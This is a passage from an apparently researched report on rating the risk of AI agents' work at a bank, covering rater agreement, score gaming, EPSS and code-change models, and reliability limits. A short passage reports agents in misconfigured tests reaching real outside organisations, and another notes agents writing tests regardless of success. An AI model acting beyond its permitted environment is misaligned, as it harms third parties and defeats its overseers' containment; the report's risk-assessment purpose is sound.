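A language model could rate every artifact in the bank's queue repeatedly at little cost. *Beyond the Mandate* gives some indication of how consistent such a rater might be, although its models looked for weaknesses and didn't score them. Its scanner has two parts that use a language model and one that applies fixed checks. The researchers ran each part five times on test systems with 18 planted weaknesses. The two model-based parts made 12 different detections, 4 of which appeared in only some runs. The fixed checks gave the same results every time.

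The same paper used a model to judge whether threats in the researchers' catalogue also appeared in a list generated by another model. The judging model proposed 32 full or partial matches. The researchers accepted 31 and changed one from full to partial. That is close agreement, but they knew the model's verdicts and reasons when they checked. The bank should have its engineers rate the artifacts before they see the model's ratings, to find out how well the two agree.

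Five runs of one model also shouldn't be treated as five raters, because they may share the same misunderstanding. Fixing the model's random seed, as the researchers did for the judge, helps make its answers repeatable but doesn't make them correct. A model may also trust what it reads about an artifact, as the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment did.

### What makes ratings more consistent

In the CVSS study, raters who consulted the official documents during their work gave more correct answers, as did raters who could correctly answer seven test questions about the documents. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge made no detectable difference. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the improvement, since careful people may be more likely to open them, and all the factors together explained only about 12% of the variation. About 30% of the participants had never read the documents.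 Wunder and colleagues suggest putting better guidance into the online calculator that most people already use. The bank could likewise print the description of each level on the rating form, along with the cases people most often get wrong.

Reference cases may also help. The bank could have every new rater score the log message, the credit threshold and the deletion script, and compare their scores with the agreed ones. *Beyond the Mandate* used practice examples for a similar purpose, but it had no comparison group without them, so its results don't show how much they contributed.

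Requiring evidence helps raters focus their disagreements on specific material. Huang and colleagues list the files that count as evidence for each control, and they score a control 0 if it has none. When the two assessors disagreed, they reexamined the same files. If the evidence was still ambiguous, they kept the lower rating for the control, which can raise the assessed risk but cannot lower it.

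Raters should also work independently before they discuss anything, because if they have to agree in the end, their agreement is no evidence that another pair would reach the same result. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchRisk, a scheme for rating how far people can rely on AI benchmarks. Reviewers read the public documents for 26 benchmarks and decided which of 196 safeguards each one had. A first and a second reviewer discussed every score until they agreed, so their agreement has this limitation. Discussion was still useful, because it sometimes led them to clarify the wording of a question and apply the new wording to all the benchmarks.

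Five co-authors therefore scored one benchmark separately. All five gave the same answer for 117 of the 196 safeguards. On average, two raters agreed 79% of the time, compared with about 56% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.53. Most disagreements came from reviewers' errors or from questions that required subjective judgement. The bank could run a similar test every few months by having several raters score the same 30 artifacts and recording their first answers before they discuss them.

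### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Raters can agree on an inaccurate rating. In BenchRisk, every failure starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and each safeguard reduces it by a fraction that reviewers chose by judgement. Two safeguards that each halve the likelihood leave it at 0.25. McGregor and colleagues say that assessors don't define a likelihood function in the statistical sense, so 0.25 doesn't mean that the failure will happen in a quarter of cases, even if every reviewer agrees on that number.

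Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, so adding more of them helps only if most understand the question. For two of the five flaws in the Scope test, the official documentation implies that the answer is yes, but about 60% of raters said no. If the bank took a majority vote of three such raters, it would get the wrong answer about 65% of the time, compared with 60% if it asked only one. If each rater were instead right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time.

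Two scores can also disagree about the same flaw and both be right, if they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with other systems for scoring software flaws and found kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while EPSS, one of the other systems, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. The low kappas mainly show that one score shouldn't be substituted for another.

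### Rating to get a result

The raters discussed so far were trying to answer honestly, but a hurried team has a reason to give its own work a low risk score. Murphy and Matthews add that a high rating can force a team to pay for more controls. They cite earlier work on organisations but don't measure how often teams deliberately lower their ratings.

Raters can choose their answers to get the score they want. One participant in the CVSS study described choosing an answer arbitrarily to lower the result to "low", apparently because the calculated severity seemed too high for the flaw. That motive was honest, but a team under deadline pressure could do the same thing.

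At the bank, the top tier starts at 16 and the deletion script scores 17. Its owner could bring the score down to 15 by arguing that impact should be 3 instead of 4 and likelihood 2 instead of 3. Each change looks like a reasonable difference of opinion, so a reviewer who sees only this artifact may not object. Such changes are easier to detect across many artifacts. If about ten artifacts a month score 14 and about ten score 17, but 25 score 15 and only two score 16, somebody without a stake in the work should rate the 15s again. The cluster at 15 may have an innocent explanation, such as a common type of artifact that happens to get that score.

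A team can also split a large change into small ones. Suppose a floor rule puts any script that deletes more than 10,000 records in the top tier, and a team needs to delete 60,000. It could submit seven scripts that each delete fewer than 9,000. If all seven contain the same mistake about dates, the bank loses as many records as it would have from one script. The team may have split the change innocently, since engineers generally prefer small changes, which are easier to review. The bank should allow small changes but calculate the impact rating from everything the team submits for the same task.

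The third method is to declare fewer permissions than the system has. In *Recursive Governance*, an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy level of 5 scores 15 before its tools are counted, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. Leaving a single tool off the form would keep the agent in the lowest tier. The owner may do this unintentionally, for example if an engineer grants the agent extra access to fix an urgent problem and forgets to remove it. Reading the permissions from the system that enforces them would be safer than asking the owner.

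### When the declaration is false

A false declaration can do more damage to a score than an ordinary disagreement between raters. Murphy and Matthews suggest this formula, with each rating from 1 to 5:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

A system with the top ratings for likelihood and impact, and controls that deserve a 3, should score 10. If its owner claims a 5 for the controls, it scores 0. One unchecked claim could therefore give the bank's most dangerous system the lowest possible score.

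BenchRisk openly accepts this kind of risk by planning to let benchmark authors score their own work without requiring evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that benchmark authors know details outsiders can't see, and that a claim in a research paper is no stronger than a direct statement. Benchmark authors do have inside knowledge, but they also benefit from a good score. The highest-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk, as the paper discloses. Asking benchmark authors for the details and then checking a random sample would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge.

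In the exercise by Huang and colleagues, the two assessors differed by two levels only once, on vulnerability scanning, which one rated 0 and the other 2. The researchers explain that a project's documentation can describe security checks that its build process doesn't enforce. A rater who accepts the description will give credit for a control that may not run, even if nobody has lied. The best evidence that the scan is enforced is a recent record of it blocking a faulty change.

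One organisation's mistake can affect others. In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real outside organisations. A risk score based on the tests' declared isolation would have been too low.

Suppose the bank runs a similar test and the rater gives it a 1 for impact because the declaration says the agent can't affect anything outside the test. If the other four ratings add up to 8, the total is 9 and the test goes in the lowest tier. But if the agent can reach other organisations' systems, impact should be 5, which raises the total to 13 and triggers the floor rule for severe impact. A second rater who read the same declaration would probably also have given a 1, so comparing their ratings would not have revealed the error. The uncertainty rating might not have helped either, since both raters would have thought they knew how the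 test worked.

Someone other than the test's owner should confirm that the agent's environment can't connect to anything outside, both before the test starts and whenever the configuration changes. Until someone has confirmed this, the bank should rate the test as if the agent had outside access.

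## Do statistical models predict harm better where outcomes are recorded?

Statistical models usually predict better whether something will go wrong when outcomes are recorded, and in computer security the difference is large. A model fitted to past attacks can find most of the software flaws that attackers will use, with about an eighth of the work required when using a severity score. It can also take its inputs straight from the records, which removes some of the disagreement between raters. But such a model normally doesn't predict how much damage will follow, so it can replace only part of the bank's score.

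### How to build a statistical model

Suppose the bank wants to predict which of its agents' code changes will cause trouble. It first defines an outcome that two people reading the records would agree on, such as "within 90 days, an engineer undid the change or traced an incident to it". The time limit has to be long enough for problems to appear. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of the software flaws that attackers eventually exploit are first attacked within 139 days of publication, so counting only the first 30 days would miss more than half of them. At the bank, 90 days might be enough for a change to a log message but not for a change to a credit threshold.

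Next, the bank chooses *features*, the facts the model uses to make its prediction, such as how many programs depend on the file. These have to be available when the agent submits the change. A model that used the number of customer complaints after release would do very well on old data but be useless for deciding what to release.

Fitting then finds the weights that best match the recorded outcomes. *Logistic regression*, a simple and common method, adds up weighted features much as a heuristic score does, then turns the total into a probability. Suppose a routine change has a 1% chance of causing trouble, or odds of 1 to 99. If, in the records, touching customer data triples the odds and editing an unfamiliar file doubles them, a change that does both has odds of 6 to 99, or a 5.7% chance.

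Other methods, such as XGBoost, build a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. They can learn, for instance, that large changes are risky only in certain files, but the score for a particular change is harder to explain.

The bank should test the model on later data, because a model with many features can fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur. If the model learned from changes up to June, the bank should test how well it predicts the outcomes of changes from July onwards. To measure discrimination, the bank counts how many of the harmful changes the model ranked near the top. To measure calibration, it compares the predicted probabilities with how often harm occurred.

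The result is a probability with an error range, which a heuristic score can't provide. Suppose the model gave each of 200 later changes a 5% chance of causing trouble, and ten of them did. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 9%. If an error would cost $50,000 and a $200 review catches 39% of errors, the review prevents an average loss of $585 to $1,755, which is more than it costs across the whole range.

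Probabilities can also be combined. If a server has 20 flaws, each with an independent 2% chance of attack this month, the chance that attackers try at least one is 33%.

Some fitted models give a rank rather than a probability. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes IronMiner, a score that the defence company Lockheed Martin fits to a government list of exploited flaws. A score of 7 means that a flaw is more likely to be attacked than 70% of all flaws, but it doesn't show whether the chance of attack is 2% or 20%.

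### Software flaws: severity against probability

Security teams can't fix every published flaw, so many of them fix those with a CVSS score of 7 or more. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* how they built the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). They used 192,035 published software flaws and 6.4 million records of attempted attacks, successful or not, from sensor networks around the world. The model has 1,477 features, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. They fitted the final model to data up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December 2022.

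The predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). EPSS scored 0.0162, which is low partly because attacks are rare. About 4% of the flaws were attacked that month, so a model that gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. EPSS's error was about 60% lower.

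The comparison with CVSS is much more striking:

| Test | Strategy | Share of flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, 2022 | CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| Version 3, 2022 | EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| Version 3, 2022 | CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| Version 3, 2022 | EPSS, same workload | about 15% | 90.4% |
| Version 4, 2025 | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% |
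| Version 4, 2025 | EPSS, similar coverage | 6% | about 75% |

A team that picked 58.1% of the flaws at random would catch about 58.1% of the exploited ones, so CVSS does only 1.4 times as well as chance at that workload. EPSS does 11 times as well as chance at a workload of 7.3%.

The 2025 figures come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. In that test, about 6% of the flaws that CVSS selected came under attack within 30 days, compared with 47% of those that EPSS selected. The company has since announced version 5 for June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scores 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. The announcement has no new coverage figures for CVSS, so the version 4 figures are the most recent.

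All of these results come from people who develop EPSS. Koscinski and colleagues studied 600 flaws in Microsoft's products and found a less favorable result. According to Hellsten and colleagues' account of the study, only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score before the attack.

The 19.9% is weaker evidence against EPSS than it seems. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, attackers will exploit about 100 of them, all with scores below 0.5. A team that wants to catch most attacks has to set its cut-off much lower, as the 0.088 in the table shows. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because no cut-off can catch a flaw that the model hasn't scored.

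### What the comparison leaves out

CVSS does badly in these tests partly because it rates severity, not the chance of attack, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges. The comparison is therefore fair only for predicting exploitation, though many teams do use CVSS for that purpose. EPSS would have no obvious advantage at predicting which flaws would do the most damage, since *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that EPSS neither estimates impact nor accounts for an organisation's own defences.

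Ranking flaws by their chance of attack can give a different order from ranking them by expected loss. Suppose the bank has one flaw with a 30% chance of being attacked, where a successful attack would cost £1,000, and another with a 1% chance, where it would cost £1 million. EPSS ranks the first flaw higher, but its expected loss is £300 and the second's is £10,000. (These figures count every attempted attack as successful, so they overstate both losses.) The bank should use EPSS for the probability and make its own estimate of the damage.

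The CVSS ratings still have some predictive value, because EPSS uses them among its features. They seem more useful as inputs to a fitted model than as a ranking.

### Code changes at Meta and Prime Video

Meta's Diff Risk Score does for code changes roughly what EPSS does for flaws. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes its use during code freezes, periods such as weekends and Black Friday when few engineers are available or many people are using the service. At first, Meta's release engineers decided which changes to hold back. Experts then listed the risky parts of the codebase, but the list needed constant updating and was imprecise. Meta would hold back even a change that only added a comment to a risky file.

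A logistic regression replaced the list. It predicts whether a change will cause a severe incident, using about a dozen features chosen from nearly 100. These include how many files the change touches, how well its author knows them, and whether the code belongs to a critical service. Meta holds back the changes with the highest scores. Their authors can wait until the freeze ends, reduce the risk, or ask a manager for an exception.

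Abreu and colleagues used past changes to compare this model with a language model that they had trained further on changes that did or didn't cause incidents:

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Both models did much better than chance, but even with the better one, more than half of the incidents came from the 90% of changes that Meta would have let through. Neither model did as well as the earlier illustration, in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of incidents.

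Without the extra training on incidents, the same language model caught fewer incidents than the regression at all three levels, so its training on code didn't make up for the lack of incident records.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) shows how to get a risk score from a language model. The model is prompted to answer with a single character, 1 if the change could cause an outage and 0 if not. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, and each team can set its own cut-off. The score still needs a calibration check, because a model that assigns "1" nine times the probability of "0" may not be right nine times out of ten.

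Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem during live sport, when it blocks every release. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) traced incident reports back to the code changes responsible, which gave them 149 risky changes and 2,831 others. Their model uses only features of the change and the files it touches, so it needs no information about who wrote the change and works on new projects.

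The XGBoost model caught about 117 of the 149 risky changes (78.8%) and raised about nine false alarms, so 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same task with a few examples but no further training, caught about 116 and raised more than 600 false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Claude model tested, so newer models may narrow the gap.

Measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply its conditions are nested, predicted trouble much better than the number of lines changed. Dropping the size measures barely changed the results.

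These results are probably too optimistic, however. Kurup and colleagues split the changes into ten groups and tested each group with a model fitted to the other nine, so a model could learn from later changes and be tested on earlier ones. The risky changes also came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes could end up in both the training and the test data. Logistic regression caught only 19.9% of the risky changes, which is surprisingly far from the XGBoost result given that both methods used the same features. Testing on changes made after the training data would show how much of the XGBoost result holds up. For now, Kurup and colleagues intend the model to flag changes for people to review, not to block releases by itself.

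### Changes that AI wrote

The bank can't assume these results carry over to its agents, because neither study reports separate results for AI-written changes. Some features may mean something different for an agent. Meta's model, for example, uses the author's experience with a file, but an agent that has edited a file fifty times may retain nothing about it.

A model fitted to human changes could also rank agents' changes correctly but be poorly calibrated for them. If similar changes fail twice as often when agents write them, the model will still rank the riskiest ones first, but it will understate the expected loss from agents' changes by half. The security flaws that Bhati reports in agent-written code make this a realistic worry. The bank should therefore check calibration separately for agents' changes.

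Old records may also make the agents look better than they are. In the coding sessions Bhati describes, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' saved changes. A model fitted to saved changes is therefore fitted mostly to code that a person chose to keep. If the bank then lets agents save their work directly, the model will have to score the kind of code that people used to discard.

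It also isn't obvious which features will predict harm. Bhati cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. The number of tests an agent writes would then be a poor predictor of whether its change is safe, though the number somebody else wrote might be a better one.

### Sending unusual cases to people

A firm that has no record of harm may still have a log of how its staff handle their work. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use such a log to decide which steps an agent may take alone. Their data cover 251,734 purchases by a multinational company, from order to payment. They describe each point in a purchase by the last step taken, the type of item, how the firm checks the invoice, the value, and whether a person or a system acted. In their main tests, a case goes to a person if any of these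 is true:

- The log holds fewer than 50 earlier cases at the same point.
- The next steps in those cases varied too much. The measure is *entropy*, which is 0 bits if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps are equally common, and 2 bits if four are. Pal and Bhattacharya try several limits, including 1.5 and 2 bits.
- The average value at that point is too high. The value score runs from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, and the limit is 0.6. If the highest average were £1 million, anything above about £4,000 would go to a person.

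These tests roughly correspond to uncertainty, likelihood and impact, but unlike in a summed score, a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. The inputs come from records, but people chose the limits by judgement, so the method is partly a heuristic.

To test the method, Pal and Bhattacharya fitted it to the earliest 80% of purchases, then used the rest to simulate an agent that always takes the most common next step. With a limit of 2 bits, the method was fairly well calibrated on this later data. The accuracy predicted from the log for steps the agent took alone was 67.5%, and the actual accuracy was 63.7%.

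The results are worse for whole purchases. The agent handled 42.3% of purchases without involving anyone, but it matched the log at every step in only 16.1% of all purchases. So in more than six out of ten purchases it handled alone, at least one step differed from the log.

Here "wrong" only means different from what the staff did. An agent that records an invoice before a delivery may have done no harm, even if the staff did the reverse. An agent that reads the documents could also do much better than one that copies the most common step. But the log can also lead the method to understate risk. If staff always skip a required check, the entropy is 0 and the method treats skipping the check as safe, unless one of the other tests stops it.

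Across the full log, raising the entropy limit from 1.5 to 2 bits increases the share of purchases that run without a person from 7.1% to 49.6%. The increase is so large because most purchases pass through a few common points, such as recording an invoice, where the entropy is between 1.5 and 2 bits.

More detail also leaves fewer comparable cases. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each point only by the last step taken, 3.2% of moves from one step to the next belonged to a type with fewer than 1,000 examples. With the full description, 12.5% did. The bank would face the same trade-off if it looked for past scripts that closely resemble the deletion script.

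### Why a simple sum can do nearly as well

The best defence of simple scores is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. He looked at predictions such as graduate students' performance and psychiatric patients' diagnoses. Sums that gave every factor equal weight often predicted new cases nearly as well as sums with weights fitted to data, and better than experts' judgement.

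This works because moderate changes in the weights usually have little effect on the ranking. If the ideal score counts one factor twice as much as another, and the two factors are unrelated and equally spread out, an equal-weight sum has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score. If the factors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as related risk factors might, the correlation with the ideal score rises to 0.98. Fitted weights also contain errors, especially when there are few records, and those errors can easily reduce accuracy more than using equal weights does.

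This holds only if people choose relevant factors and know whether each one raises or lowers risk. If the second factor in the example has the wrong sign, the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.32. The bank would make this mistake if it added verifiability without first reversing its scale. Irrelevant factors also lower the correlation. If only one of five uncorrelated factors matters, the equal-weight sum has a correlation of just 0.45 with that factor.

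The tests of EPSS also show how much the choice of factor matters. Jacobs and colleagues tried a rule that selects flaws based only on whether Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, includes them. Attackers used 60.5% of the flaws this rule selected, compared with 6.1% of those with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more. However, the rule caught only 14.9% of all exploited flaws. Catching more than 80% of them with a small workload required the full model and millions of records.

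A fitted model is worth the effort when there are many recorded outcomes. If the bank has only forty recorded failures and twenty possible features, the fitted weights would largely reflect chance, and an equal-weight sum would be a sensible choice. The bank can still attach rough probabilities to that sum. If 6 of 300 past artifacts that scored between 10 and 15 went wrong, it can expect about 2% of similar artifacts to go wrong.

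Dawes's result applies to sums that predict one outcome, so it gives less support to the bank's present score, which mixes factors that predict failure with factors that describe the damage. A sum of likelihood, difficulty of checking and autonomy might predict which artifacts do harm, but there is no reason to expect criticality to improve that prediction.

### Where fitted models go wrong

Using a fitted model relies on the future resembling the model's records. Empirical Security says that the third version of EPSS slowly lost a little accuracy over two years. Updating a model can also cause trouble. When the fourth version added data on malware, the same EPSS cut-off selected a different number of flaws, so a team that kept its cut-off would have seen its workload change for no visible reason. The bank's records could go out of date faster if the model underlying its agents changes often.

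The records can also be biased. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the sensors behind EPSS mostly monitor systems that face the public internet and detect only attacks they have been set up to recognise. They are less suited to medical devices and industrial equipment. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. A government at war might have a very good reason to attack a substation, but they note that EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in substation equipment because criminals who want money have little reason to attack it.

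Records of code changes have similar gaps. At Prime Video, a change counts as risky only if engineers traced an incident to it. A change whose fault nobody noticed or traced may count as safe, and the model then learns that similar changes are safe. The bank's records will likewise depend on which artifacts people inspected.

People may also adapt to the model. Jacobs and colleagues worry that attackers could plant misleading data or switch to exploiting flaws that have low scores, although they know of no evidence that this has happened. At the bank, a team that learns which features raise its score could rearrange its work to avoid them.

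The code-change models also leave out severity. Meta's model counts every severe incident as the same outcome, whether it breaks one feature for an hour or exposes the private data of millions of people. The bank could fit a separate model for each level of damage, but the models for the worst levels would have the fewest records to learn from.

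## What can be estimated when harms are rare or new?

An organisation can still put an upper limit on the probability of a rare or new harm. It can also roughly estimate that probability by splitting the path to the harm into steps that it can observe or ask experts about. Both methods are much less precise than predictions from a model based on ample records.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the bank's artifacts would permanently destroy customer records, and its agents submit 10,000 artifacts a year. The bank would then lose records about once a decade and need about a century to collect ten cases. In that century it would replace the model behind its agents many times and presumably fix the cause of each loss. The old cases would therefore be weak evidence about the current agents, and the bank would have no cases for a new kind of work.

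### The rule of three

A record with no failures still contains some information. If a script fails with probability p each time it runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper limit on p, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

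p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, after 300 clean runs the bank can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, it needs about three million clean runs.

The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

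The limit gives little reassurance when the harm is large. If a failure of the deletion script would cost £50 million, 300 clean runs are still consistent with an expected loss of up to £500,000 per run. The more often the script runs, the lower its failure rate must be. If it runs every night and the bank wants at most a 1% chance of a failure in a year, the rate has to be below about one in 36,000 per run. Supporting that claim would take about 109,000 clean runs, or roughly 300 years of nightly use.

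### When clean runs don't count

The rule assumes independent trials. If the bank runs the script 300 times on the same copy of the database, it will get the same result each time and learn about as much as from one run. If it runs the script ten times on each of 30 different copies, the limit is about 10%, not 1%.

The system also has to stay the same while clean runs are counted. After a failure, an engineer will change the script, and the new version could contain a new fault. Strictly, the count then restarts from zero.

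Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. A script tested on 300 ordinary nights may never have run on 29 February or handled a reopened account. Someone also has to notice the failures. If the bank checks only that the script finished without an error message, several of the 300 "clean" runs could have deleted the wrong records.

### The 1993 results on software reliability

Two 1993 papers worked out what these limits mean for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

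Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli looked at one program whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its bugs were removed. If that trend continued, they estimated, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees software run without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again before it first fails. For example, after 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000.

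An observer who wants to claim much more has to start with a strong belief that the software is good, and that belief needs evidence too. A good track record for the method that produced the software provides only limited evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n projects should give the next project an (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. If all 20 of an agent's scripts so far have been good, the next one still has a 1-in-22 chance (about 5%) of being bad.

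Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, but the versions can fail on the same inputs. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. The bank should expect something similar if it has two agents write the deletion script and compares the results, since both could misread the same retention rule.

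These results mean that testing alone can't show, before a system enters service, that it almost never fails. The military standard *MIL-STD-882E* avoids failure probabilities for software partly for this reason. Software that reliable could still exist, and testing could still support more modest claims, or very high ones about systems that work slowly but can be tested quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing.

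The deletion script is closer to this exception than to an aircraft's flight controls. If each test takes ten seconds, one computer could run 109,000 in under two weeks. The hard part would be finding 109,000 realistic and sufficiently different databases to test on.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers have made long tests easier to run, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

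Their 1993 paper also suggests avoiding the problem by designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The bank's 90-day holding area for deleted records would serve as such a mechanism.

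### Event trees

If there are several safeguards, the bank can estimate the chance that all of them fail. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with the harm and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose 2% of the agent's deletion scripts select the wrong records, the trial run on a copy of the database misses 20% of those, and the backup fails to restore the lost records 10% of the time. The chance of all three failures is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or one permanent loss in 2,500 scripts. By the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take about 7,500 scripts without a permanent loss. The individual failures are common enough to measure separately with a few hundred scripts, planted faults and practice restores.

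The multiplication is valid only if each figure is estimated assuming the earlier failures have happened. Suppose the bank makes its test copy from the backup. A table missing from the backup would then disable both safeguards for that table, because the trial run couldn't reveal that the script deletes records from it and the bank couldn't restore them.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can represent this kind of shared cause. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from each fact to the facts it affects. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

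In the example, a node for "backup incomplete" would have arrows to both "trial run misses the fault" and "restore fails". Suppose the backup is incomplete 10% of the time, and both safeguards fail whenever it is. When the backup is complete, the restore always works and the trial run misses 11% of faults. Overall, the trial run still misses about 20% of faults and the restore fails 10% of the time. But they now fail together 10% of the time instead of 2%, which raises the estimated chance of a permanent loss fivefold, to one in 500 scripts.

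The network also shows how new evidence should change the estimate. If an engineer discovers that the backup is missing a table, the chance of a permanent loss from the next script rises from 0.2% to 2%. A score that rates likelihood and verifiability separately can't link the discovery to the chance of loss.

### Asking experts

Some steps have no records, so someone has to estimate them. If a few experts simply meet to do this, the most senior or confident person may sway the rest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful procedure called the IDEA protocol. Each expert works alone, writes down their reasons, and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss their differences and make a second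 set of estimates in private.

*Monte Carlo simulation*, the kind of repeated random sampling that *CORTEX* uses, combines the answers into a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they estimated the yearly loss with and without AI help for the attackers:

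yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four factors by 30%, the yearly loss would nearly triple because the formula multiplies them.

The researchers linked the factors to *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. For example, an expert might estimate how much more often an attack would succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve a certain hacking task. The estimates can then follow AI progress without a new study for each model. With AI as it stood in October 2025, the expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks.

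Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also very lopsided. Their average was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss.

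The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the loss show how sensitive the method is to the estimated ranges. The language model's output attributed the reduction to AI tools getting in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. But the researchers also found that its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, and this alone lowers the average. For quantities, they used a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If damage is most likely to be £1 million but could range from £0.1 million to £10 million, the average is £2.35 million. If the range shrinks to between £0.5 million and £1.5 million, the average falls to £1 million, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

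Human experts make these mistakes too. One estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Experts who disagreed more with the group should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, and the bank should be just as cautious about figures from a one-hour meeting of its own engineers.

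### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The cyber model examines nine scenarios in detail, so it can miss a harm that nobody thought to include. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues prioritises breadth. It adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various chains of events are to damage a reactor's core.

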